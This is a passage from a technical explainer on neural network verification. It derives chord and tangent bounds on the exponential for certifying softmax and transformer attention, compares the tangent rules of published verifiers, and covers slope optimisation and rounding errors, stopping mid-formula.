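# Linear bounds on the exponential function for certifying softmax and attention in neural networks

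## What a verifier has to bound in a softmax layer

A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about a trained network's outputs for a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, whereas ordinary testing tries one input at a time. Most verifiers that are fast enough for networks of useful size bound each non-linear function above and below by straight lines, which are easy to add, scale and minimise.

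Softmax is harder to bound linearly than most functions. It turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each number and dividing by the total. It appears at the end of classifiers and in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The exponential alone is easy to bound, but the division can make the bounds loose because the same exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

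### The certification problem

The classifier considered here computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation set $S$ around a correctly classified input $x_0$ contains every input for which the prediction must stay the same. For images, $S$ is usually a box in which each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). For text, they chose one or two words of a sentence and let each word's vector move anywhere within a ball of radius $\epsilon$.

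Write $f_c$ for the score of the correct class and $f_y$ for that of a rival. The difference $m(x) = f_c(x) - f_y(x)$ is the margin, and the task is to prove, for every rival $y$, that

$$\min_{x \in S} m(x) > 0.$$

An attack that fails to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small image network and a picture of an eight. A gradient-based attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no perturbation of size 0.1 that changed the network's answer. Exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

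Computing the minimum exactly is infeasible for most networks. The problem is NP-complete even when the only non-linear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Fast verifiers therefore compute a lower bound $L$ that is sound, meaning it may be below the true minimum but provably never exceeds it. If $L > 0$, the bound is a certificate, a proof that the prediction holds on all of $S$.

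If $L \le 0$, the result is inconclusive. The network may have a real weakness, or the distance between $L$ and the true minimum (the gap) may be too large. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the second case a false alarm and attributes it to the error that verifiers introduce when they approximate the non-linear parts of the network. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) mainly criticizes existing attention verifiers for having no guarantee on how loose they are, which leaves a user unable to tell a weak certificate from a fragile model.

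### Softmax and one attention head

For numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, softmax returns the weights

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, n.$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every $s_j$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the weights depend only on the differences between the inputs.

An attention head uses these weights to mix information from different positions in a sequence. Each position holds a vector, called a token vector here. To compute its output at one position, the head multiplies that position's vector by a trained matrix to get a query $q$. Two further matrices give a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each position $j$ that the head can read from. The rest is three steps:

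$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

The $s_j$ are the attention scores (distinct from the class scores at the end of the network), the $a_j$ are the attention weights, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. GPT-2 small, the language model in Ataei's experiments, has 12 layers with 12 such heads each, and $d_k = 64$.

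An attention head has other nonlinear steps besides softmax. When the input tokens change, the query and keys can both change, so each score is a product of two varying quantities. The output also multiplies varying weights by varying values. A verifier needs bounds for both products as well as for the softmax between them.

### Why the last softmax can go and the others cannot

Many classifiers end in a softmax that converts class scores into probabilities. For the certification problem above, a verifier can delete it. The ratio of two output probabilities is

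$$\frac{p_c}{p_y} = e^{f_c - f_y},$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when $f_c > f_y$. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, drop the final softmax on the same ground: the largest input gives the largest output. Most of the verification literature does likewise and works on the numbers before the softmax, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, point out. The shortcut fails once the property concerns the probabilities themselves, for instance that the network's confidence stays below 90%.

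It also fails inside attention, where the sizes of the weights matter as well as their order. Suppose a head reads from two positions whose values are the single numbers 0 and 10. With scores 1 and 0, the second weight is 0.27 and the head outputs 2.7. With scores 10 and 0, the order is the same, but the second weight falls to 0.00005 and the output to 0.0005. Later layers use that output, so a verifier that tracked only the ranking of the scores could prove very little about the final margin.

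### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to bound a network is to keep a lower and an upper bound on every intermediate value. Gowal and colleagues call this interval bound propagation when it is applied through a whole network. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, maps a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ into a box with centre $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W| r$, where $|W|$ is the entrywise absolute value of $W$. For an increasing function such as the exponential, the verifier applies the function to the two ends of the interval. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

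Each of these rules gives the exact range of each output of a single operation on a box. The error arises between operations, because interval arithmetic treats the results of each step as if they could vary independently, even when they come from the same input. For example, if $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, then $x - x$ is zero, but subtracting the interval from itself gives $[-2, 2]$.

The margin is a difference of this kind, since both class scores depend on the same hidden values. Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss at the last layer by merging that affine layer with the subtraction and bounding the margin directly from the layer before. They also found that training a network against interval bounds makes those bounds tight. This training cut the verified error rate on the MNIST handwritten digits from an earlier 19.32% to 8.05%, with perturbations of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Networks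 trained in the ordinary way do not have this advantage when they are verified.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps more of the dependence because it bounds each intermediate value with two linear functions, one below and one above, instead of two numbers. Its best-known forms are CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, and DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

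The verifier first finds an interval for the input of each non-linear operation. It then picks one line that stays below the function on that interval and one that stays above it. Replacing a function with simpler bounds that enclose it is called relaxation. Affine operations don't need relaxation because they are already linear.

Then the verifier works backwards from the margin. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden values, so it can replace each hidden value $h$ by one of the two lines in terms of earlier values. The sign of the coefficient decides which. Suppose $h$ enters the margin as $c\,h$, and $\ell(z) \le h \le u(z)$, where $z$ is the input of the operation that produces $h$. Then

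$$c\,h \;\ge\; \begin{cases} c\,\ell(z) & \text{if } c \ge 0, \\ c\,u(z) & \text{if } c < 0. \end{cases}$$

A negative coefficient turns the inequality round, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line there. For an upper bound on the margin the choice is the reverse. The result is again linear, and the verifier repeats the step one operation earlier until only the network's input remains:

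$$m(x) \ge w \cdot x + b \quad \text{for all } x \in S.$$

When each coordinate of $x_0$ can move by at most $\epsilon$ within $S$, the smallest value of the right-hand side is $w \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the procedure works because linear combinations of linear bounds are still linear bounds. The method scales because no step uses an optimisation solver.

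A network with two operations is enough to show the whole procedure. Let the input $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$. The first operation computes $h = e^x$, and the second computes the margin

$$m = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}x - h.$$

Interval arithmetic bounds $h$ within $[0.368, 2.718]$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ within $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The resulting lower bound on the margin is $3 - 0.5 - 2.718 = -0.218$, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. This bound combines the value of $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ at $x = -1$ with the value of $h$ at $x = 1$, although $x$ cannot take both values at once.

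For linear bounds the verifier needs two lines for the exponential. The curve bends upwards, so the chord through its endpoints lies above it and a tangent lies below:

$$1 + x \;\le\; e^x \;\le\; 1.543 + 1.175x \qquad \text{on } [-1, 1].$$

The coefficient of $h$ in the margin is $-1$, so the lower bound takes the upper line:

$$m \ge 3 + 0.5x - (1.543 + 1.175x) = 1.457 - 0.675x.$$

This lower bound is smallest on $[-1, 1]$ at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.782, so the margin is positive on the whole set and the verifier can certify it. The bound equals the true minimum here because the worst input is an endpoint, where the chord touches the curve. The upper bound is looser. Replacing the curve with the lower line gives $m \le 2 - 0.5x$, which is at most 2.5, while the true maximum is 2.153, near $x = -0.69$. The gap of 0.347 comes from using that particular tangent.

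In a deeper network, an interval that is too narrow for an intermediate value can make the final bound unsound, because a line that is valid on $[-1, 1]$ may cross the curve outside it. An interval that is too wide forces the lines further from the curve. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recommend running the same backward procedure for every intermediate value that needs an interval, as if it were the output of a smaller network. This takes more computation than interval arithmetic but gives tighter intervals.

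Early versions of the method covered particular architectures, and each new architecture required new derivations by hand. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended it to any network that a program can represent as a graph of elementary operations, and released the software as auto_LiRPA. They proved that if the bounds for each operation are valid, the final bound is also valid. Adding a new operation therefore requires only valid linear bounds for it. Li and colleagues list the exponential, the reciprocal and softmax among the supported operations.

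Any tangent would have been a sound bound in the example above, and a different one would have given a smaller gap. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, makes use of this choice. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it, for ReLU networks, as searching a family of valid lower bounds for the one that gives the best final result. If the result is still inconclusive, a verifier can split the perturbation set into smaller boxes and bound each separately, since lines fit a curve better on a shorter interval. Both the search and the splitting take extra computing time.

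Shi and colleagues measured how much linear bounds improve on interval bounds in a transformer. They trained small transformers to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews and tested how far one word's vector could move, in Euclidean distance, before the certificate failed.

| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
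| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each figure is an average over ten reviews. The last column is a ceiling on the true answer, because a point between words might change the prediction sooner, so the linear bounds may be closer to the true answer than they look. Interval bounds are still useless here at any depth, and linear bounds fall from 48% of the ceiling to 7% as the network grows from one layer to three. These models were also easier to verify than usual, because Shi and colleagues had removed the variance terms from layer normalization (a rescaling step between layers) to get tighter bounds.

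The direction of the computation also affects the certified radius and the running time. Shi and colleagues compared the backward procedure with a forward one, which carries linear functions of the input up through the network. On still smaller models, the forward version certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, and the backward version certified 0.947 in 140 seconds. Running forward through the attention layers and backward elsewhere certified 0.946 in 26 seconds.

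### Three keys with scores between −1 and 1

Suppose an attention head reads from three positions, and the verifier has established only that each score lies in $[-1, 1]$. The scores then range over a cube. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) calls this kind of region a score box, which gives each score its own interval and doesn't record how the scores depend on one another. The verifier has to bound how large and how small the first attention weight can be over this box.

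The weight $a_1$ rises with $s_1$ and falls with $s_2$ and $s_3$. Its maximum is therefore at $s = (1, -1, -1)$ and its minimum at $s = (-1, 1, 1)$:

$$\frac{e}{e + 2e^{-1}} \approx 0.787, \qquad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 2e} \approx 0.063.$$

Interval arithmetic, applied one operation at a time, gives much looser bounds. The numerator $e^{s_1}$ lies in $[0.368, 2.718]$ and the sum of three exponentials in $[1.104, 8.155]$. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest by the smallest, gives the interval $[0.045, 2.463]$, although the weight can never exceed 1. The upper end is too high because the division treats the two occurrences of $e^{s_1}$ as independent, which allows $s_1$ to be 1 in the numerator and $-1$ in the denominator.

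For this loss there is a cheap cure. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_1}$ gives

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_2 - s_1} + e^{s_3 - s_1}},$$

in which the numerator no longer varies. Each difference lies in $[-2, 2]$, and putting the ends of that interval into the formula returns exactly $[0.063, 0.787]$. Wei and colleagues use these constant bounds as the starting point for tighter ones. The same rule appears in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023), with proofs that it is sound and that no smaller interval would be.

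The cruder calculation still overstates the range of $a_1$ when the perturbation is small. With score intervals of $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the true range has width 0.089, while the quotient of intervals has width 0.134, about one and a half times as wide. The ratio tends to exactly 1.5 as the intervals shrink. Interval bounds on attention are what Ataei calls first-order, meaning that their gap shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation, so they overstate the possible movement by a fixed fraction however small the perturbation becomes.

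Even exact intervals for the individual weights don't capture the constraint that the weights sum to 1. If all three values equal 5, this constraint means the head outputs 5 whatever the scores. A verifier that multiplies each value by the interval $[0.063, 0.787]$ and adds the results can only bound the output between 0.95 and 11.8. With the cruder interval, the upper bound is 36.9.

The score box itself can be just as misleading. All three scores depend on the same query, so perturbing it may push them up or down together. If they always moved by equal amounts between $-1$ and 1, every weight would stay at one third, but the box would be the same cube as before. The best possible bound on the first weight from that box alone would still be $[0.063, 0.787]$.

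## Upper and lower lines for the exponential on an interval

In the three-key example, the verifier was given only the range $[-1, 1]$ for each score, and it bounded the weights by constants. To get bounds that vary with the scores, it must first place one line above each exponential and one line below it. Let $[l, u]$ be the interval containing a score $x$, with width $w = u - l$. There is a single best upper line but no single best lower line, and published verifiers choose the lower line by different rules.

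### The chord and the tangents

The exponential is convex, which means that for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1

$$e^{(1-\theta)l + \theta u} \;\le\; (1-\theta)\,e^l + \theta\, e^u.$$

As $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1, the left side follows the curve from $l$ to $u$ and the right side follows the chord between the same endpoints. The chord

$$c(x) = e^l + \frac{e^u - e^l}{w}\,(x - l)$$

is therefore a sound upper line. It is also the lowest one at every point of the interval. Any sound upper line has height at least $e^l$ at $l$ and at least $e^u$ at $u$, and a line that is no lower than the chord at both ends is no lower in between.

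For the lower line, take the tangent that touches the curve at a point $d$:

$$t_d(x) = e^d\,(1 + x - d).$$

Convexity also means that the slope of the curve increases with $x$. To the right of $d$ the curve is steeper than the tangent at $d$, and to the left it is flatter, so it lies above the tangent on both sides. Every tangent is therefore a sound lower line for all real $x$, including those in $[l, u]$.

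A tangent point outside the interval gives a looser lower bound than the nearer endpoint does. The derivative of $t_d(x)$ with respect to $d$ is $e^d(x - d)$, so the line's height at $x$ increases as $d$ moves towards $x$. If $d$ is below $l$, moving it up to $l$ raises the line over the whole interval. Inside the interval, moving $d$ raises the line at some points and lowers it at others. At each $x$, the highest tangent is the one touching the curve there, so no tangent is best everywhere.

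### How far the chord lies above the curve

Let $t = x - l$ be the distance from the left end, and write the slope of the chord as $e^l(1+y)$, with $1 + y = (e^w - 1)/w$. The gap between chord and curve is then

$$c(x) - e^x = e^l\left(1 + (1+y)\,t - e^t\right).$$

Its derivative in $t$ is zero where $e^t = 1 + y$, that is, where the curve runs parallel to the chord. Putting $t = \ln(1+y)$ back into the formula gives the largest gap:

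$$D = e^l\left((1+y)\ln(1+y) - y\right), \qquad y = \frac{e^w - 1}{w} - 1.$$

Ataei proves this formula and two simpler upper bounds on $D$, namely $w^2 e^u/8$ and $e^u - e^l$. When $w$ is small, $y$ is close to $w/2$ and the bracket is close to $y^2/2$, so $D$ is about $w^2 e^l/8$. This approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as the interval widens.

| Interval | Exact largest gap $D$ | $w^2e^l/8$ | $w^2e^u/8$ | $e^u - e^l$ |
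|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-0.1, 0.1]$ | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0055 | 0.200 |
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0.558 | 0.184 | 1.36 | 2.35 |
| $[-2, 2]$ | 3.03 | 0.271 | 14.8 | 7.25 |

Across these rows, the gap grows faster than the square of the width. It is 111 times larger in the second row than in the first, and 5.4 times larger in the third than in the second, while quadratic growth would give factors of 100 and 4. For very wide intervals the gap approaches $e^u$. On $[-10, 10]$ it is about 80% of $e^{10}$, since near $x = 7$ the curve is at about 1,100 and the chord is at about 18,700.

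On narrow intervals, linear bounds are much tighter than constant ones. For a score in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, interval arithmetic gives constant bounds on the exponential that are 0.2 apart, while a chord and a suitable tangent are only about 0.005 apart.

Because of the factor $e^l$, the gap depends on the interval's position as well as its width. Shifting an interval down by 5 divides the gap by $e^5$, about 148, so a wide interval around a very low score can have a smaller absolute gap than a narrower one around a high score. Splitting an interval also reduces the gap more on the left than on the right. If a verifier cuts $[-1, 1]$ at zero, the largest chord gap falls from 0.558 to 0.078 on the left half but only to 0.212 on the right half, so a second cut would help more on the right.

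### Three places for the tangent point

One natural aim is to minimize the area between the curve and the lower line. The tangent at the midpoint $(l+u)/2$ does this. The area under a line on an interval is the interval's width $w$ times the line's height at the midpoint. A sound lower line cannot be above the curve there, so the area under it is at most $w\,e^{(l+u)/2}$, and only the tangent at the midpoint reaches that value. The same argument works for any smooth convex function.

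Some verifiers have a constraint that rules out the midpoint. A zonotope represents each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, shared variables that each range over $[-1, 1]$. To pass a value $x$ through the exponential, the verifier replaces $e^x$ with $\lambda x + \mu + \beta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a new noise symbol. This is a band of constant height $2\beta$ around a line of slope $\lambda$, so the upper and lower lines must have the same slope.

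The thinnest such band lies between the chord and the tangent parallel to it, which touches the curve at

$$d = \ln\frac{e^u - e^l}{u - l}.$$

At this point $d$, the chord is $D$ above the curve, every sound upper line is at least as high as the chord, and every sound lower line is at most as high as the curve. A band of constant height must therefore be at least $D$ high, and the chord and its parallel tangent are exactly $D$ apart, which is this minimum. The same tangent also has the smallest worst-case gap of any sound lower line, because a line less than $D$ from the curve at both ends would be above the tangent throughout the interval, and so above the curve at $d$.

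Softmax adds another requirement, because its denominator is a sum of exponentials. A tangent increases with $x$, so its lowest value on the interval is

$$t_d(l) = e^d\,(1 + l - d),$$

which is positive only if $d < l + 1$. Suppose three scores each lie in $[-2, 2]$ and the verifier uses the tangent at the midpoint, $1 + x$, for each exponential. Its lower bound on the denominator is $3 + s_1 + s_2 + s_3$, which equals $-3$ when all three scores are at $-2$, although the true sum never falls below 0.406. If the verifier takes the range of the denominator from that line, the range includes zero and the reciprocal has no finite bound. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports this kind of failure on wide sets of scores and avoids it by decomposing softmax differently.

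The table compares the three choices. The capped tangent point is $l + 0.99$, just inside the limit.

| Interval | Tangent point $d$ | Lower line | Value at $l$ | Area lost below the curve | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | midpoint, 0 | $1 + x$ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| $[-1, 1]$ | parallel to chord, 0.161 | $0.985 + 1.175x$ | −0.190 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| $[-1, 1]$ | capped, −0.01 | $1.000 + 0.990x$ | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
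| $[-2, 2]$ | midpoint, 0 | $1 + x$ | −1 | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| $[-2, 2]$ | parallel to chord, 0.595 | $0.734 + 1.813x$ | −2.893 | 4.32 | 3.03 |
| $[-2, 2]$ | capped, −1.01 | $0.732 + 0.364x$ | 0.004 | 4.33 | 5.93 |

The interval $[-1, 1]$ is a borderline case because its width is exactly 2. The midpoint equals $l + 1$, so the midpoint tangent reaches zero at the left end and the cap barely changes the lower line. On $[-2, 2]$, the cap flattens the lower line so much that at $x = 2$ the line is only at 1.46, while the exponential is at 7.39.

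### The rules of two transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues use the chord above and, below, the tangent at

$$d = \min\left(\frac{l+u}{2},\; l + 1 - \Delta_d\right), \qquad \Delta_d = 0.01.$$

This is the midpoint unless that would make the line negative, zero or very close to zero at $l$. The second term applies when the interval is wider than 1.98.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced a verifier called DeepT, which is based on zonotopes and so starts from the parallel tangent. Wei and colleagues state the resulting tangent point as

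$$d = \min\left(\ln\frac{e^u - e^l}{u - l},\; l + 1\right).$$

Under this rule, the cap takes effect at a width of about 1.75, a slightly smaller width than under the other rule, because the parallel tangent touches the curve to the right of the midpoint.

The difference comes mainly from how the two verifiers store their bounds. Shi and colleagues carry separate upper and lower lines through the network, so they can choose the lower slope freely. The zonotope form uses one slope for both lines, so capping the lower slope also loosens the upper line. On $[-2, 2]$ the capped tangent has slope $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. An upper line with that slope must still clear the curve at $x = 2$, so at $x = -2$ its value is 5.92, compared with 0.135 for the chord. The band becomes 5.92 high instead of 3.03. Wei and colleagues combined the two rules for their own linear bounds, but kept the chord as the upper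 line in the capped case and let the slopes differ.

Shi and colleagues need the small margin $\Delta_d$ because they apply the exponential to the scores themselves. Every term of the softmax denominator is then an exponential that has to be relaxed, and the sum of the lower lines must be strictly positive. Bonaert and colleagues write the denominator as $1 + \sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}$. The constant 1 keeps it positive even if every lower line touches zero, so a cap at exactly $l + 1$ is enough. However, the exponentials now take differences of scores, which can have wider intervals. For three scores in $[-1, 1]$, a score box gives each difference the interval $[-2, 2]$, where the chord gap is 3.03 instead of 0.558. A zonotope can give a narrower interval than the box if the two scores share noise symbols that cancel in the subtraction.

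Bonaert and colleagues certified radii 28 times larger on average than the previous state of the art. That comparison is between whole verifiers, so it is only weak evidence of which tangent rule is better.

A verifier could also do without the cap. Interval arithmetic gives the denominator a positive range, since the lower end is a sum of exact values $e^l$. The verifier can relax the reciprocal on that range and use the tangents only when it substitutes back to the scores. This is sound because the true denominator lies in the range, even where the lower line falls outside it.

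### Why the smallest area can give a worse certificate

Area measures the average gap over the interval, but a certificate depends on the value of the final linear bound at its worst input, which may be at an endpoint of the interval or inside it.

The two-step network used earlier to illustrate linear bound propagation shows the difference. Its margin was $m = 3 + \tfrac12 x - e^x$ on $[-1, 1]$, and the midpoint tangent gave an upper bound of 2.5 on a true maximum of 2.153. Now take the tangent at $d = \ln\tfrac12 \approx -0.693$ instead. Its slope is exactly $\tfrac12$, so the terms in $x$ cancel and

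$$m \;\le\; 3 + \tfrac12 x - \tfrac12\,(1 + x + 0.693) \;=\; 2.153.$$

The bound is now exact, although this tangent loses an area of 0.66 below the curve, nearly twice as much as the midpoint tangent.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example in which the choice decides whether the proof succeeds. Their network has two inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and two hidden neurons that apply the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The margin works out as

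$$m = 7\,\sigma(x_1 - x_2) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2).$$

The lines of smallest area have slope 0.204 and give a lower bound of $-0.079$ on the margin, so the proof fails. Tangents at the ends of the interval have slope 0.104 and give a lower bound of 0.177, although they lie much further from the curve on average.

The different weights on the two sigmoids explain the result. The worst input for both bounds is $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1$, which puts the first sigmoid at the left end of its interval. There the endpoint tangent is at 0.121 and the smallest-area line is at 0.064, so the tangent is tighter by 0.057, and the margin multiplies this difference by 7. The smallest-area line is tighter by 0.143 for the second sigmoid, but that sigmoid has a weight of only 1.

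They then compared verifiers on 20 image classifiers with S-shaped activations. VeriNet, which minimises area, certified the larger average radius on 13 of them, and DeepCert, which uses parallel lines, on the other 7. The two differed by less than 3% on every network, so neither rule has much advantage when applied to every neuron without regard to the rest of the network. They also proved that on networks whose weights are all non-negative, a particular choice of lines for each neuron gives the tightest bound for the whole network. In such a network every output rises with every input, so the location of the worst case is known in advance. Attention layers have weights of both signs, so this result does not apply to them.

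### Optimising the tangent points

The best tangent depends on the rest of the network, so α-CROWN's search over valid lower bounds is useful here too. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2025) describes this search for ReLU. When the input interval contains zero, any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. The verifier computes the final bound, takes a gradient ascent step on every $\alpha$ to raise it, and resets any $\alpha$ outside $[0, 1]$ to the nearest endpoint.

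The same procedure works for exponentials with $d$ in place of $\alpha$. Backward propagation from the margin to the input consists of sums, products and choices based on sign, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient with respect to all tangent points at once. To tighten an upper bound on the margin, the verifier steps against the gradient.

In the two-step network, the upper bound on the margin as a function of the tangent point is

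$$B(d) = 2.5 + d\,e^d \qquad \text{for } \ln\tfrac12 \le d \le 1.$$

Starting from the midpoint $d = 0$ with a step size of 0.3, three steps of gradient descent give the following.

| Step | Tangent point $d$ | Upper bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.500 |
| 1 | −0.300 | 2.278 |
| 2 | −0.456 | 2.211 |
| 3 | −0.559 | 2.180 |

The bound is smallest at $\ln\tfrac12$, where it equals the true maximum of 2.153. Below that point, the worst input switches from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$ and the bound gets worse again.

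Every row of the table is a valid bound because each $d$ gives a true tangent. The gradient affects only which of these bounds the verifier computes, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best value so far. The search problem is not convex in general, so the verifier may settle on poor tangent points, which make the bound looser but still sound. If the exponential appears in a denominator whose range is computed from the lines, the verifier must also keep each $d$ below $l + 1$. The tangent is sound without this limit, but the limit keeps the reciprocal finite.

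Chevalier and colleagues applied the method to sigmoids and compared it with α-CROWN on random networks with four hidden layers, running both for 300 steps. In one experiment with 1,000 neurons per layer, their bounds were 0.06% to 0.81% tighter and took about 10 seconds to compute, compared with 83 for α-CROWN. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, their bounds were usually looser, by up to 32%. They attribute this to using plain interval arithmetic for each neuron's input interval, while α-CROWN took extra time to compute tighter intervals. A looser interval can therefore outweigh the benefit of better slopes.

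The intervals matter even more for the exponential, because $l$ and $u$ completely determine the chord used as the upper line. Optimising tangent points cannot reduce the chord's gap of $D$, so the only ways to improve the upper line are to narrow the interval or split it.

### Using many tangents in a linear program

Linear bound propagation has to pick one lower line at a time, since it replaces each exponential by a single linear expression. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, has no such restriction. It can treat the value of the exponential as a separate variable $h$ and require

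$$h \le c(x), \qquad h \ge t_{d_1}(x), \quad h \ge t_{d_2}(x), \;\dots,\; h \ge t_{d_K}(x).$$

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) use this relaxation in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* for properties that involve a classifier's softmax output. They start from the region between the curve and the chord and replace its curved lower boundary with tangents, so that a linear-programming solver can handle it.

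A few tangents give a much tighter lower bound than one. On $[-1, 1]$, the midpoint tangent alone is up to 0.718 below the curve. With tangents at $-1$, 0 and 1, the largest gap is 0.208, at the point where the tangents at 0 and 1 cross. For the two-step network, these three tangents reduce the upper bound on the margin from 2.5 to 2.209. The gap between neighbouring tangents and the curve shrinks roughly with the square of their spacing, so adding more tangents quickly brings the margin bound close to 2.153.

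Unlike the lower bound, the upper bound does not improve with more inequalities. The region between the curve and the chord is the smallest convex set that contains the curve on $[l, u]$, so any method that relaxes one exponential to a convex set has at least the chord gap $D$. Ataei's conic certificate uses exactly this region. Its solver handles the curved lower boundary directly, so the chord is the only source of error in its treatment of a single exponential.

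Running the solver takes time. Qin and colleagues needed about 3 to 10 seconds per input for their largest image classifier, which had 860,000 parameters. Bound propagation avoids the solver, but it cannot simply carry several lines for each neuron. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that the number of constraints grows exponentially when piecewise linear bounds pass from layer to layer.

Optimising the tangent points recovers some of this advantage. In the two-step network, the best single tangent gives 2.153, the value that the linear program approaches with many tangents. The two values agree because of duality, which means that the best combination of a linear program's constraints gives the same value as the program itself. For ReLU networks, Chevalier and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the slopes in α-CROWN correspond to the dual variables of such a program.

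### S-shaped functions

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) take more care to bound than the exponential. They bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, so a tangent that starts below the curve can cross it. On $[-2, 2]$, for example, the tangent to the sigmoid at $-0.5$ is unsound as a lower line because it reaches 0.965 at the right end, where the sigmoid is 0.881.

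For tanh, Shi and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the interval lies to the left of zero, the function is convex there, and they use the chord above and the midpoint tangent below, as for the exponential. If it lies to the right, the function is concave, and they use the chord below and the midpoint tangent above. If the interval contains zero, the lower line passes through the right endpoint of the curve and touches the curve somewhere to the left of zero, while the upper line passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve somewhere to the right of zero. No simple formula gives these tangent points, so Shi and colleagues find them by binary search.

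Slope optimisation for the exponential also needs limits on the slopes. Chevalier and colleagues compute in advance the smallest and largest slope allowed for each line, and after every gradient step they move any slope outside that range to the nearest limit. The soundness proof for the sigmoid relies on this step, because a line with a slope outside the range can cross the curve. A tangent to the exponential cannot cross it, so it is sound without this step.

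### Rounding

All of the above assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers to a limited precision. A chord touches the curve at its endpoints, so if rounding lowers it there by any amount, it is no longer an upper bound.

The chord for $[-1, 1]$ in the two-step network illustrates this when its coefficients are rounded to three decimals, as in $1.543 + 1.175x$. At $x = 1$ this line gives 2.718, which is below $e \approx 2.71828$. The resulting lower bound on the margin, 0.782, is slightly above the true minimum of 0.78172, so it is not strictly sound. The printed coefficients in the sigmoid example have the same defect. At the left end of the interval, the lower line with slope 0.104 and intercept 0.329 is at 0.121, above the sigmoid's value of 0.119. With more digits, the certified margin falls from 0.177 to 0.164, which is still enough for the proof.

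Each basic operation in single-precision arithmetic has a relative error of at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, but a verifier carries out a very large number of operations, and some of them magnify earlier errors. For example, if $l$ and $u$ are close to zero and only $10^{-6}$ apart, their exponentials agree in almost all their digits, and subtracting them can leave an error of about 10% in the slope of the chord. When $l = u$, the slope formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the software has to treat that case separately.

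The order of operations also affects the result. The slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* give the sum $2^{-24} + 1 - 1$ as an example. In single precision, adding from left to right gives 0, because $2^{-24}$ is too small to change 1. Computing $1 - 1$ first gives $2^{-24}$.

Outward rounding repairs all of these errors by always rounding in the safe direction: upper bounds up and lower bounds down. For a chord, rounding both coefficients up is not always enough, because a larger slope lowers the line at negative $x$. A safer procedure accepts whatever slope $k$ the computer has produced and then chooses the intercept to fit it:

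$$b \;\ge\; \max\left(e^l - k\,l,\; e^u - k\,u\right),$$

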